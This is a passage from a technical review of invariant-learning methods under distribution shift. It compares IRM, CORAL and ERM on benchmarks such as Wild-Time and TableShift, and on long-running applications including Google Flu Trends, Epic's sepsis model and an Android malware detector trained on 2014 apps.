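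| e in second environment | IRMv1: causes | IRMv1: effects | Extrapolated penalty: causes | Extrapolated penalty: effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 | 1.01 | 0.56 |

The extrapolated penalty applies the idea behind MM-REx to IRM's penalties instead of its errors. It improved on IRM in every case, and the researchers tuned both methods without test data. But when the environments were most alike, neither method got an error below 1 in the "causes" columns, which is the error of a predictor that gives the causes no weight. Results for e = 2 varied widely between runs.

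The same study found that a small penalty is weak evidence of invariance. On Colored MNIST, IRMv1 reduced its training penalty almost to zero and reached a test accuracy of 64.7%. A variant that also penalizes differences between the environments' penalties reached 68.1%, although its training penalty stayed higher.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one factor at a time in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. The usual task was to find four stable features among twenty, using four environments. Their measure of diversity, γ, is roughly the largest difference between environments in an unstable feature's average, given the stable features.

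| Change | Stable features found before | Stable features found after |
|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.1 to 0.6 | 20% | 100% |
| Samples per environment from 200 to 2,000 | 70% | 100% |
| Number of stable features from 8 to 3 | 73% | 100% |
| Signal-to-noise ratio from 1 to 10 | 75% | 93% |

Picking four of the twenty features at random would also find 20% of the stable ones on average, so at γ = 0.1 the search was no better than chance. In a linear model with normally distributed noise, Zhou and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed per environment is proportional to

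k(d − k) / (E · γ²)

where d is the number of features, k the number of stable ones and E the number of environments. Doubling the number of environments halves the requirement, while reducing γ from 0.6 to 0.1 multiplies it by 36. If the environments do not differ at all, no sample is large enough.

The formula assumes that the environments reveal every unstable combination of features. The condition proved sufficient for this requires more environments than unstable features, as in the theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which means at least 17 environments in the usual task. The experiment succeeded with four, probably because each feature was a separate input that a method could check by itself, which is not the case when the inputs are pixels.

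The search may be impractical even with enough data. Trying every subset of features reached the same accuracy as the best fast method with up to 27 times fewer samples. Zhou and colleagues also construct problems that an exhaustive search can solve with a moderate sample but that no fast algorithm can solve, assuming that another problem is intractable. This is a worst-case result, and they do not present it as typical of real data.

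Results on their version of Colored MNIST are harder to interpret. With 2,000 images and identical training environments, accuracy in the worst group was 54% for ERM and 61% for IRM. When the probability of swapping the colour differed by 0.8 between environments, the accuracies rose to 76% and 84%, so diversity helped both methods by about the same amount. If there were two environments of equal size, this difference would make colour nearly useless in the pooled data, which would explain ERM's gain. IRM's lead with identical environments cannot come from comparing them, so its penalty may also help in another way, such as by limiting how closely the network fits the training data. These scores are not comparable with the original ones, because a greyscale model reached 93% here, above the original limit of 75%.

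### From constructed data to real data

These experiments show that an invariant method can ignore a strong but unstable feature in favour of a weaker, stable one. In the coloured digits, this required clearly different environments, tens of thousands of images and a heavy penalty. ERM failed on the same data, and more images did not help. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for data pooled from several sources, states that IRM's advantage is limited in practice, partly because the method depends on sample size and on how strong and common the misleading correlation is.

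The experiments cannot show how often real data meet these conditions, because the researchers supplied the stable feature and decided how the environments would differ. One condition can be partly measured. Zhou and colleagues suggest first training an ordinary model, then measuring how much each learned feature's correlation with the label varies across environments. If the typical variation is small, they recommend collecting more diverse environments before collecting more samples. Large variation shows only that some relationships have changed. No one can test whether the others will last, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that "only time can tell" whether one has chosen well.

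## Benchmarks built from real records

With real records, nobody knows which features are stable, or whether any are, so a benchmark can only compare methods, usually against ERM, on records from later years or other places. But the shifts actually happened, and no researcher built in a stable feature. DomainBed had found almost no difference between ERM and other methods on its image collections. Later benchmarks tested whether this also held for hospital records, news and survey tables.

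### Wild-Time

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, put together five dated datasets with six prediction tasks.

| Prediction | Input | Training years | Test years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | American high school yearbook portraits | 1930–1970 | 1971–2013 |
| Land use (62 types) | Satellite images | 2002–2012 | 2013–2017 |
| Readmission within 15 days | Diagnosis and treatment codes from a Boston hospital | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
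| Death in hospital | The same codes | 2008–2013 | 2014–2019 |
| News section (11 types) | HuffPost headlines | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
| Research field (172 types) | Titles of preprints on arXiv | 2007–2016 | 2017–2022 |

The main test trains a model on the earlier years and compares its accuracy on all the later years with its accuracy on held-out records from the training years. Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets on which accuracy fell substantially and gradually. They also tried a range of dates for dividing past from future, and kept the one with the largest gap between the two accuracies for ERM. The benchmark therefore can't show how often models lose accuracy over time, and its drops are larger than they would have been with an arbitrary date.

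Invariant methods need environments, but dated records have no natural boundaries. Yao and colleagues slid a window along the training years and treated each position as an environment. With seven years and a window of three, the environments are years 1–3, 2–4, 3–5, 4–6 and 5–7. Neighbouring environments share two of their three years, which makes them more alike. If the strength of an unstable relationship rises by the same amount c every year, the first and last years differ by 6c, but the first and last windows differ by only 4c. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, smaller differences between environments made unstable features harder to find.

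Overlapping windows nevertheless gave better results than separate ones on most tasks. But on the satellite images, separate windows raised IRM's accuracy from 45.0% to 49.7%. For the hospital tasks, the choice of window could add little variety because the training data contained just two distinct periods. The database gives admission dates only as three-year blocks to protect patients' privacy.

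The benchmark covers 13 methods. One of them, CORAL, penalizes differences between environments in the averages and covariances of the learned features. Another, *fine-tuning*, trains one model on the training periods in order, so the most recent periods influence it most. Like the other methods in this test, it gets no labels from the test years. The table lists scores averaged over three training runs. All are accuracies except those for death in hospital, which is measured by *AUC*, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

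| Task | ERM, training years | ERM, later years | IRM, later | CORAL, later | GroupDRO, later | Fine-tuning, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 82.0 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 44.3 |
| Readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 62.2 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
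| Preprint titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 42.3 | 39.1 | 50.3 |

ERM lost between 4 and 18.5 points, with an average loss of 11.5, well below the 20% in the paper's abstract. No method closed the gap, and none was consistently better than ERM. The methods ranked similarly when Yao and colleagues used only 30% of the records from each training period, and when they trained a model at each date and tested it on the next few periods.

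The preprint titles produced the clearest result. IRM was ten points less accurate than ERM, and both methods' scores varied by only about one point between runs. Fine-tuning was more than four points better than ERM. An example in the paper suggests why. The phrase "neural network attack" used to be typical of computer security and later became more common in machine learning. Under this kind of concept drift, a method that looks for the same relationship in every window can do little with such phrases except ignore them. Fine-tuning learns their most recent meaning, which helps more with next year's titles than ignoring them does.

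In predicting deaths in hospital, the three invariant or worst-case methods in the table scored higher than ERM, and CORAL led by 5.1 points. This is much weaker evidence. Across three runs, the standard deviation of AUC was 9.0 points for ERM and 2.6 for CORAL, so the standard error of the difference is about 5.4 points. CORAL's score in its worst test period was also slightly lower than ERM's (64.8 against 65.8). With separate windows, CORAL's average was 71.6, again below ERM's.

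Wild-Time tested IRM with a penalty weight of 1 on every task. The candidate weights that Ahuja and colleagues used for coloured digits started at 10,000. The two set-ups differ in other ways, so the weights are not strictly comparable, but Wild-Time does not show how IRM would have performed on these data with a heavy penalty.

### Hospital records across years

Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, tested invariant methods in more detail on intensive-care records from the same Boston hospital. They divided the patients into four periods: 2008–2010, 2011–2013, 2014–2016 and 2017–2019. Four hours after a patient's admission, a neural network had to predict four outcomes:

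- death in hospital within seven days;
- a stay of more than three further days;
- sepsis within seven days;
- invasive ventilation within 24 hours.

They first measured what happens if a hospital never updates its model. For an ERM model trained on 2008–2010 data, AUC fell most for sepsis. It was 0.090 lower in 2017–2019 (95% confidence interval 0.080 to 0.101), or 9 points on the scale used above. Long stays also showed a clear shift, while the other two outcomes changed less.

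The main comparison trained all methods on data from 2008–2016 and tested them on data from 2017–2019. Besides ERM, it included IRM, GroupDRO, CORAL and two other methods that make the learned features similar across periods. Some versions also received up to 1,500 unlabelled records from the test period. Each combination of task and method used 20 networks, compared with three runs in Wild-Time.

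Some of these models were significantly better than ERM and others significantly worse, but Guo, Pfohl and colleagues describe all the differences as relatively small and conclude that the methods failed to produce more robust models. The abstract gives a range of −0.003 to 0.050 for the differences in AUC without specifying whether positive values favour ERM. Unlabelled records from the new period made no meaningful difference, however many the methods received, which is unsurprising if P(Y|X) had changed.

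To make the numbers easier to interpret, they calculated what would happen to 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if doctors acted on any predicted risk above 10%.

| Training data and method | Test period | Sepsis cases missed (of 11) | False alarms (of 89) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010, ERM | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010, ERM | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016, ERM | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
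| 2008–2016 and unlabelled new records, adversarial learning | 2017–2019 | 3 | 28 |
| 2017–2019, ERM | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

Adversarial learning trains the features so that a second network cannot identify which period a patient comes from. Its results were almost the same as those of ERM trained on the same years. Adding the 2011–2016 records to the original ERM model's training data helped more, with two fewer missed cases and three fewer false alarms. Across the four outcomes, these extra years raised ERM's AUC by up to 0.049, but its AUC remained up to 0.071 below that of a model trained on the new period.

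This study also tested the effect of the penalty weight. The researchers chose it using validation records from 2014–2016, the training period closest to the test period. This usually led to small weights that hardly affected training, as with DomainBed's validation on training environments. Larger weights did not improve performance, so weak penalties alone do not explain the result. However, the study had only three training periods, far fewer than the theorems on linear models require for data with hundreds of unstable features.

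The size of a shift also depends on the inputs. In Wild-Time, the AUC for predicting death at this hospital fell by 18 points, while death was among the more stable outcomes in the study by Guo, Pfohl and colleagues. The two tests defined the outcome and the patient group differently, but the difference in inputs may matter more. The Wild-Time model received only diagnosis and treatment codes, while the other model also had laboratory results, prescriptions, bedside measurements and demographic data. Part of the larger drop in Wild-Time may come from changes in how the hospital assigned codes.

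Much of the same team then tried an approach without an invariance penalty. In *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023) used records from Stanford's hospitals. They trained a network to predict each patient's medical codes for the next day from all earlier days, which requires no outcome labels. They then froze the network and used its internal summary of each patient as the input to a logistic regression. They compared this with a logistic regression on indicators of which codes and abnormal results a patient's record contained. They trained both regressions on patients admitted in 2009–2012.

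With the pretrained network, AUC fell less over time than with the simpler inputs for two outcomes, but more for a third. For stays of a week or more, the average loss was 1.3%, compared with 4.5% for the simpler inputs. For transfers to intensive care, the loss in 2017–2021 was 3.3%, compared with 8.0%. For readmission within 30 days, the loss was 7.3% with the pretrained network and 4.4% with the simpler inputs. The pretrained network's predicted probabilities were also sometimes less well calibrated.

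Guo, Steinberg and colleagues suggest that the network learns a more complete representation of the patient, which may have a more stable relationship to the outcome than single codes do. That would be a kind of invariance, but nothing in the training enforces it. They did not test this explanation or compare any invariant-learning methods. Performance also improved with more pretraining data, but the larger datasets extended to later years, so part of the improvement may come from more recent information.

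### Shifts between places and groups

Tables of survey answers or administrative records often come from many regions, schools or hospitals, which make more natural environments than windows of time. Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from such tables and tested 19 methods. Ten of the tasks had several training environments, so they could be used to test IRM, V-REx and similar methods.

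No method consistently did better than ordinary gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard choice for tabular data. The robustness methods tended to reduce the gap between accuracy in familiar and new environments, but they did so by losing accuracy in the familiar ones without gaining any in the new ones. A small gap is therefore a poor goal in itself. A model whose accuracy falls from 79% to 78% has a smaller gap than one that falls from 85% to 80%, but the second is more accurate in both environments.

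Across all tasks and methods, accuracy in the familiar environments and the change in P(Y), the share of cases with each label, together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy in the new environments. A separate measure of change in P(Y|X) showed no clear relationship with the accuracy gap. But concept drift can itself change P(Y), as it did in the early example with X equal to 0 or 1, so these results do not show which kind of shift caused the loss, or that concept drift matters little in tables.

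Other researchers put more weight on changes in P(Y|X). In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) regard these changes as common in tables and attribute them to missing variables. They contrast tables with photographs, whose labels people mostly agree on wherever they are. Two people with identical rows in a table can differ in many ways that the table does not record, and these differences may be more common in one state than in another. The formula for an unobserved cause shows that this mechanism can change P(Y|X), but not how often it does.

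One study uses three prediction tasks from a large American survey: income, change of address and public health insurance. Training on one state and testing on another gives 2,550 pairs per task, or 7,650 in total. For each pair, the study splits the loss of performance into a part due to changes in P(X) and a part due to changes in P(Y|X).

They also tried to supply some of the missing information. They wrote each row of the table as a sentence, turned the sentence into numbers with a language model, and trained a small network on the result. For models that had also received some labels from the new state, adding a Wikipedia text about the state's economy raised the F1 score on the insurance task by an average of 1.4 points, and by 1.7 points in the 500 worst pairs. The F1 score combines missed cases and false alarms. If missing variables cause most of the shift, a general text about a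 state evidently replaces only a small part of them.

A few labels helped more where the shift was severe. With 32 labelled cases from the new state, performance on the insurance task improved by 1.2 points on average over all pairs and by 5.4 points in the 500 worst pairs. The study left out invariant-learning methods because each model had only one training state. WhyShift, another benchmark of shifts in tabular data, compared 22 methods on five datasets. *Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) reports that the robustness methods in WhyShift did not consistently improve performance under shift.

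### Worst-case safety and average accuracy

Defenders of invariant methods can object that these benchmarks measure the wrong thing. The theory is about keeping error low in the worst environment, while a benchmark measures accuracy only in the environments that happened to be recorded. A method could therefore protect against a severe shift and still show no benefit on a benchmark that doesn't include one.

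Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why ERM often performs best on realistic benchmarks. The available environments usually do not reveal which features are invariant, and even when they do, a model restricted to those features may predict poorly in the environment of interest.

One example is a skin cancer model that moves between two groups of patients with different skin tones. The causes of the disease are safe inputs, but one symptom is unsafe because it looks different in the second group. Another symptom may or may not have changed. A model that uses only the causes is protected in either case, but it loses useful information if the other symptom has stayed the same. Someone interested only in the second group has no reason to prepare for every possible group.

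With a few labelled cases from the new group, researchers can test which of several candidate models works best. For linear regression, Kostin and colleagues prove that choosing reliably takes a number of labelled cases roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the best candidate and the others. This holds if there are enough data from the old group and the inputs have not shifted too far. With fewer labelled cases, no algorithm can reliably exploit the candidates. Simple validation may need a number proportional to 1/Δ², so halving Δ would quadruple the number needed rather than double it. In linear causal models, large shifts produce large differences between the candidates, so causal knowledge is most useful when the shift is large.

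In the dust example, too, the causal predictor outperformed the pooled one only once the device had become clearly less precise than in either training hospital. ERM would perform better on a benchmark with a milder shift. That result would be correct for the shift tested, but it would not show the causal predictor's advantage under larger shifts.

The shifts in most of these tests were too mild to reveal a worst-case advantage for invariant methods, even if the methods had one. On the coloured digits, ERM was right in only 17% of test cases, far below the 50% expected from guessing. In Wild-Time, ERM still identified gender correctly in 79.5% of later portraits. In TableShift, the best tree model had a gap of less than four points on half of the ten tasks suitable for invariant methods. The gaps between regions were smaller still, at 1.3 points for income, 2.4 for food stamps and 2.6 for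 voting.

A few tasks did contain large shifts. The two biggest drops in Wild-Time, about 18 points each, were on the tasks involving portraits and deaths in hospital, the only two tasks on which IRM's average was higher than ERM's. This fits the argument about severity, but IRM's leads of 1.0 and 3.3 points are small compared with the variation between ERM's runs. In TableShift, the accuracy of a model that predicts pupils' answers fell by 34.5 points at new schools. That task also had one of the largest changes in P(Y), so unstable features need not be the cause.

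The objection explains why ERM's good averages do not refute the theory, but it does not show that the trained models are safe. The worst-case guarantee applies only to a predictor that uses nothing but invariant features, and no benchmark score can confirm that IRM or CORAL has learned such a predictor. Someone who uses these methods may therefore give up average accuracy without knowing whether they have gained worst-case protection.

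### Modelling how relationships change

An unstable relationship may still be useful if it changes predictably. Suppose an input's coefficient is 1.0 in the first year, 1.2 in the second and 1.4 in the third. An invariant method would drop the input, and ERM would use the average of about 1.2. Someone who recognized the trend would predict 1.6 for the fourth year.

Helli and colleagues trained a network to make this kind of extrapolation. It builds on TabPFN, a network that takes a whole training table and the new cases as input and returns predictions without any further training. TabPFN learned to do this from millions of artificial tables. To make it suitable for drift, Helli and colleagues changed how they generated these tables:

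1. Draw a random causal model and use it to generate the inputs and the target.
2. Choose a few of its causal relationships to change over time.
3. Draw a second random causal model that takes the date as input and returns the strength of each changing relationship.
4. Generate cases for a series of dates, show the network the earlier ones with labels, and train it to predict the labels of held-out cases, including later ones.

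The network was trained on about 30 million such tables. Given a real table and the date of each case, it in effect infers which of the many drifting processes from its training could have produced the data.

On eight artificial datasets, accuracy in later periods rose from 66.5% for the best competing method to 75.4%, and AUC rose from 0.749 to 0.844. On ten real datasets, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 73.6%, but AUC rose only from 0.820 to 0.822, well within the margin of error. The predicted probabilities did become more reliable on the real data, with the average calibration error falling from 0.083 to 0.062. The combined gains in the abstract, such as the increase in accuracy from 68.8% to 74.4%, come mostly from the artificial datasets.

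Helli and colleagues attribute the difference partly to stronger shifts in the artificial data and to the complexity of real shifts. The method also assumes that later changes continue a pattern visible in the training years. In the example with the rising coefficient, if a new rule reduced the coefficient to 0.5 in the fourth year, the extrapolated value of 1.6 would be off by 1.1, and ERM's 1.2 by only 0.7.

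The same experiments included the methods from Wild-Time. The best two of these were ERM and an averaging technique, so no invariant method led on these tables either. On the real data, ERM with an ordinary neural network had an AUC of about 0.72, while the unmodified TabPFN, which does not model drift, reached 0.820. On these small tables, using a better general-purpose model raised AUC by about ten points, and modelling the drift added another 0.2 points.

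### Harder data or an outdated model

A more recent test did not change the ranking. In *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle reran several Wild-Time methods on the portraits and satellite images. They trained models at successive dates and tested each on the following years. CORAL, the only invariant method they tested, was less accurate than ERM on both datasets (87.5% against 91.8% on portraits, and 24.8% against 25.7% on satellite images). Fine-tuning was slightly more accurate than ERM on both.

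If a model's accuracy falls from one decade to the next, the model may be out of date, or the new cases may be harder for any model. The formula for squared loss has a separate term for each of these causes, but accuracy in later years combines them.

To separate them, Iovine and colleagues compare an old model with models trained on the later periods themselves. Their main measure, the Temporal Adaptation Score, is

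average accuracy of the old model over the next n periods / average accuracy of models trained on each of those periods

A score of 1 means that retraining would not have helped. Around 1970, one method was 99% accurate on portraits from its own period and 77% accurate on later ones. Its score was about 0.9, which implies that retrained models averaged about 86% on the later portraits. If so, roughly 13 of the 22 points were lost because the later portraits were harder, and 9 because the model was outdated. Iovine and colleagues suggest that appearance became more varied, so the two groups overlapped more.

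This measure is weak for comparing methods because it judges each one against its own retrained version. On the portraits, CORAL's lowest score was 82.5% and ERM's was 73.1%, but CORAL's lowest accuracy was only 61.3%, compared with 70.3% for ERM. CORAL seems to score higher mainly because retraining it produces a weaker model than retraining ERM does.

Yao and colleagues had already run a similar check. They trained ERM on records from all periods and tested it on the later years.

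| Task | Training years | Later years, trained on the past | Later years, trained on all periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 57.8 |
| Readmission | 73.0 | 61.3 | 57.2 |
| Death in hospital (AUC) | 90.9 | 72.9 | 91.0 |
| Headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 78.1 |
| Preprint titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 52.1 |

On five tasks, access to later records restored most of the lost accuracy, so the old model was mostly out of date and the later data were not much harder. On readmission, the same access made the model worse. Yao and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not explain the drop on any task, but their readmission results are better explained by harder data than by an outdated model.

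The two checks also give different results for the portraits. In the table, harder data account for only 3.4 of the 18.5 points lost, but in the calculation by Iovine and colleagues they account for more than half of the loss around 1970. The checks use different methods and periods, and their standards of comparison may also be biased in opposite directions. In the calculation by Iovine and colleagues, a model trained on a single year has only a few hundred portraits, so its low accuracy may reflect a small sample instead of difficult faces. That would make the later data look harder than they are. Yao and colleagues test on every later record and do not say whether they removed the ones used for training. If they did not, the model had already seen many of the test cases, so the last column is too high and the old model looks more outdated than it is.

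### Which assumption failed

Suppose that a benchmark does establish that a model is out of date and that IRM did not help. The score still fits several explanations, which call for different remedies:

- The inputs contain no features with a stable relationship to the target, perhaps because a cause is missing.
- Stable features exist, but the training environments were too few or too similar to identify them.
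- The environments were good enough, but the penalty was too weak, too strong or too crude an approximation.
- The method found the stable features, and they predict less well than the unstable ones did under this particular shift.

The method worked as intended in the last case. Fixing the first would require recording new variables, because better environments or a better penalty would make no difference.

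Labels from the later period can narrow this down. One can keep the features IRM learned, refit only the final classifier on some later cases, and test it on the rest. If accuracy rises a lot, the relationship between the features and the target has changed, so the features were not invariant. If it hardly rises, the relationship may have held, with the features containing too little information to predict the target. One can then train an unrestricted model on the same later cases. Much better performance suggests that the penalty discarded useful features, while equally poor performance points to missing variables or to outcomes that are hard to predict from any data.

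## Single applications followed over years: flu, sepsis and Android malware

A benchmark score combines all the reasons a model got worse, but researchers who follow one application for years can sometimes separate them. Outsiders measured large errors in Google Flu Trends and in a sepsis model from the software company Epic while both were in daily use. Neither used an invariant-learning method, so these cases don't test one, but the proposed causes of the errors include several that no invariance penalty could fix. Researchers tested such a penalty directly on Android malware by training a detector with it on apps from 2014, then running the detector on more than ten years of later apps.

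### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used the frequency of certain web searches to estimate the share of doctor visits in the United States that were for flu-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publish this share, but with a delay of about two weeks. Google's engineers fitted the first version to weekly figures from 2003 to 2007. They compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points to find the best matches, and the model used 45 terms.

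With so many candidates, some terms match by chance. Others match because they are popular in winter, and the engineers removed some of these by hand, such as searches about high-school basketball. In 2009 a new strain of flu spread outside the usual season, and the model missed it. Winter terms predict flu only when flu also follows the winter. Flu had done so in every training year, so an invariant method that treated the years as environments would probably not have rejected these terms.

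Google updated its flu model in 2009 and then made few changes until October 2013. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the model's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. They were more than 50% too high in the 2011–2012 season and, in early 2013, more than double the CDC's figure.

Changes to Google's own search engine are a more likely cause of the errors than the most common explanation, which was that alarming news had led healthy people to search for flu. The news may have contributed, but it can't explain two years of errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 that it showed possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever. Searches for flu treatments, and for ways to tell flu from a cold, tracked the model's errors closely. The evidence is indirect, because Google never published the 45 search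 terms the model used.

Under either explanation, user behaviour changed, which changed P(Y|X). If people with flu make twice as many searches as before, the same number of searches means half as much flu. A method trained on data from before 2011 could not have learned which search terms a later redesign would affect.

Recent labels would have helped more. A simple forecast based on older CDC reports and the time of year had a mean absolute error of 0.31, compared with 0.49 for Flu Trends. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23. Flu Trends also tended to repeat the previous week's error, so regularly comparing its estimates with the CDC's figures could have removed much of that error.

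### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores every hospital patient's risk of it, using a logistic regression with fixed coefficients. Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019 and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021).

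Guo, Steinberg and colleagues cite this result as an example of how a shift over time can cause harm. But the hospital and the definition of sepsis had also changed.

Epic took its labels from billing codes. It dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics (Medical Xpress, 2021). The Michigan team used a clinical definition. One of its members said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides disagreed about what sepsis is and when it begins, according to the university's article *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. A new definition changes Y, so the right prediction for a patient can change even if nothing about the patient does.

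Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They took the risk scores that the second version of Epic's model had given in 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in 2024 and compared them with three standard definitions of sepsis. For the same patients and model, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition.

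The choice of patients mattered even more. Under one definition, the AUC was 0.89 for all encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. Two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Sepsis was very rare among these patients, and many were probably easy to recognize as low-risk. A model can therefore have different AUCs at two hospitals, even if P(Y|X) is the same in both, because one treats a larger share of difficult cases.

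Comparisons between hospitals fit this explanation. A study of nine hospitals from 2020 to 2022 found that the original model did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had several health conditions (summarized in Medical Xpress, 2023). Wong, Currey and colleagues ran the original model at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The coefficients were the same at every site and the periods were close together, yet this range is about as wide as the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 and attributes almost none of the variation between sites to chance.

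One proposed cause does involve P(Y|X). The original model used antibiotic orders as an input. Clinicians order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis, so the order is partly an effect of the sepsis the model was supposed to predict, like the device reading in the dust example. How strongly an order indicates sepsis depends on how readily clinicians prescribe, which can differ between hospitals and change over time.

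Epic's second version, released in 2022, uses decision trees and a clinical definition of sepsis, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. At the four health systems, its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it did better than the original at each. All four had tuned it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of local tuning from that of the new labels and model type. The alerts may also have influenced the labels, because a doctor who sees an alert may order cultures and antibiotics, and these orders are part of the definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect on the labels less likely.

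We have little evidence about the effect of time alone. Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in the second version over about six months, a short period. More than 100 organizations still used the original version in August 2025, about ten years after its training data ended.

| Proposed cause | What changed | Change in P(Y\|X)? |
|---|---|---|
| Flu: terms that matched by chance | Nothing, as there was no real relationship | No |
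| Flu: winter terms | Flu came outside winter | Yes |
| Flu: news coverage and a redesigned search page | User behaviour | Yes |
| Sepsis: billing codes or clinical criteria | Label definition | Y itself is different |
| Sepsis: more complex patients | Site | Not necessarily |
| Sepsis: antibiotic orders as an input | Clinicians' habits | Yes, where habits differ |

### A detector trained on the apps of 2014

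Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TIF*, tested an invariant method on malware. They collected 357,344 Android apps from 2014 to June 2025 and counted an app as malware if more than four antivirus vendors had flagged it. They trained detectors only on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on all later apps. Nobody had deployed these detectors, but the test covers more than ten years of zero-shot prediction, much longer than most benchmarks.

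The main detector, DeepDrebin, is a small neural network. Its input is a long list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the app requests a certain permission, calls a certain system function or contains a certain web address. TIF (temporal invariant training framework) changes only how the network learns. It treats each month of 2014 as one environment and trains the network in two stages.

The first stage adds *contrastive* training, which arranges the network's internal representations so that apps of the same class lie close together. Malware comes in many families of related programs, so one centre per class would be too crude. TIF instead gives each class several learned reference points, or *proxies*. Let pᵢⱼ be the similarity of app i to proxy j, rescaled so that the values for each app add up to 1. The main part of the contrastive loss is the average over apps of

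−Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · log pᵢⱼ

This term is lowest when each app is much more similar to one proxy than to the others. Two further terms spread out the proxies within a class and keep the centres of the two classes apart. The first stage computes these terms separately for each month and adds them to the ordinary classification loss.

The second stage continues from the same network, applying the contrastive loss to all months together and adding a penalty that is large if rescaling the network's outputs would reduce the error in some month. This penalty is the same as IRMv1's except that TIF averages over the months. Zheng and colleagues present it as an improvement because each month has its own multiplier for the rescaling, while IRMv1 uses a single one, but this makes no difference because both methods calculate the penalty with every multiplier equal to 1.

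The table lists the F1 score averaged over the months of each test year.

| Test year | ERM | TIF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.928 | 0.069 |
| 2017 | 0.752 | 0.815 | 0.063 |
| 2019 | 0.713 | 0.769 | 0.056 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.717 | 0.028 |
| 2023 | 0.638 | 0.665 | 0.027 |
| 2025 (to June) | 0.616 | 0.654 | 0.038 |

TIF scored higher than ERM every year, and it also improved two detectors that use other kinds of features. During 2015 it performed almost as well as a detector retrained on new labels every month. Zheng and colleagues conclude that TIF slows the ageing of detectors, but over the full period its score fell by 0.274 and ERM's by 0.243. TIF starts higher and declines at a similar rate, so for most of the period it falls to a given score one to two years later than ERM.

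Dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the score for 2019 from 0.682 to 0.713, about a third of the way to TIF's 0.769. The ERM detector in the table already includes dropout. T-stability, an earlier method for linear detectors, limits the influence of features whose importance changes over the training period. It scored 0.824 in 2015, less than the same linear detector without it, but its 0.716 in 2021 was practically equal to TIF's 0.717. It scored lower in the first years and then declined more slowly, as expected of a method that discards useful but unstable features.

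### Contrastive training and the invariance penalty

TIF also includes contrastive training, so its overall gain does not isolate the effect of invariance. Zheng and colleagues added the parts one at a time.

| Test year | ERM | First contrastive stage | Both contrastive stages | First contrastive stage and penalty | Full TIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.859 | 0.902 | 0.913 | 0.900 | 0.928 |
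| 2017 | 0.752 | 0.783 | 0.782 | 0.793 | 0.815 |
| 2019 | 0.713 | 0.747 | 0.742 | 0.765 | 0.769 |
| 2021 | 0.689 | 0.704 | 0.720 | 0.731 | 0.717 |
| 2023 | 0.638 | 0.637 | 0.658 | 0.662 | 0.665 |

In 2015, the first contrastive stage accounts for 0.043 of the total gain of 0.069. Adding only the penalty to that stage lowers the score from 0.902 to 0.900. Contrastive training does not require any relationship to be the same in every month, so most of the first-year improvement comes from generally better representations.

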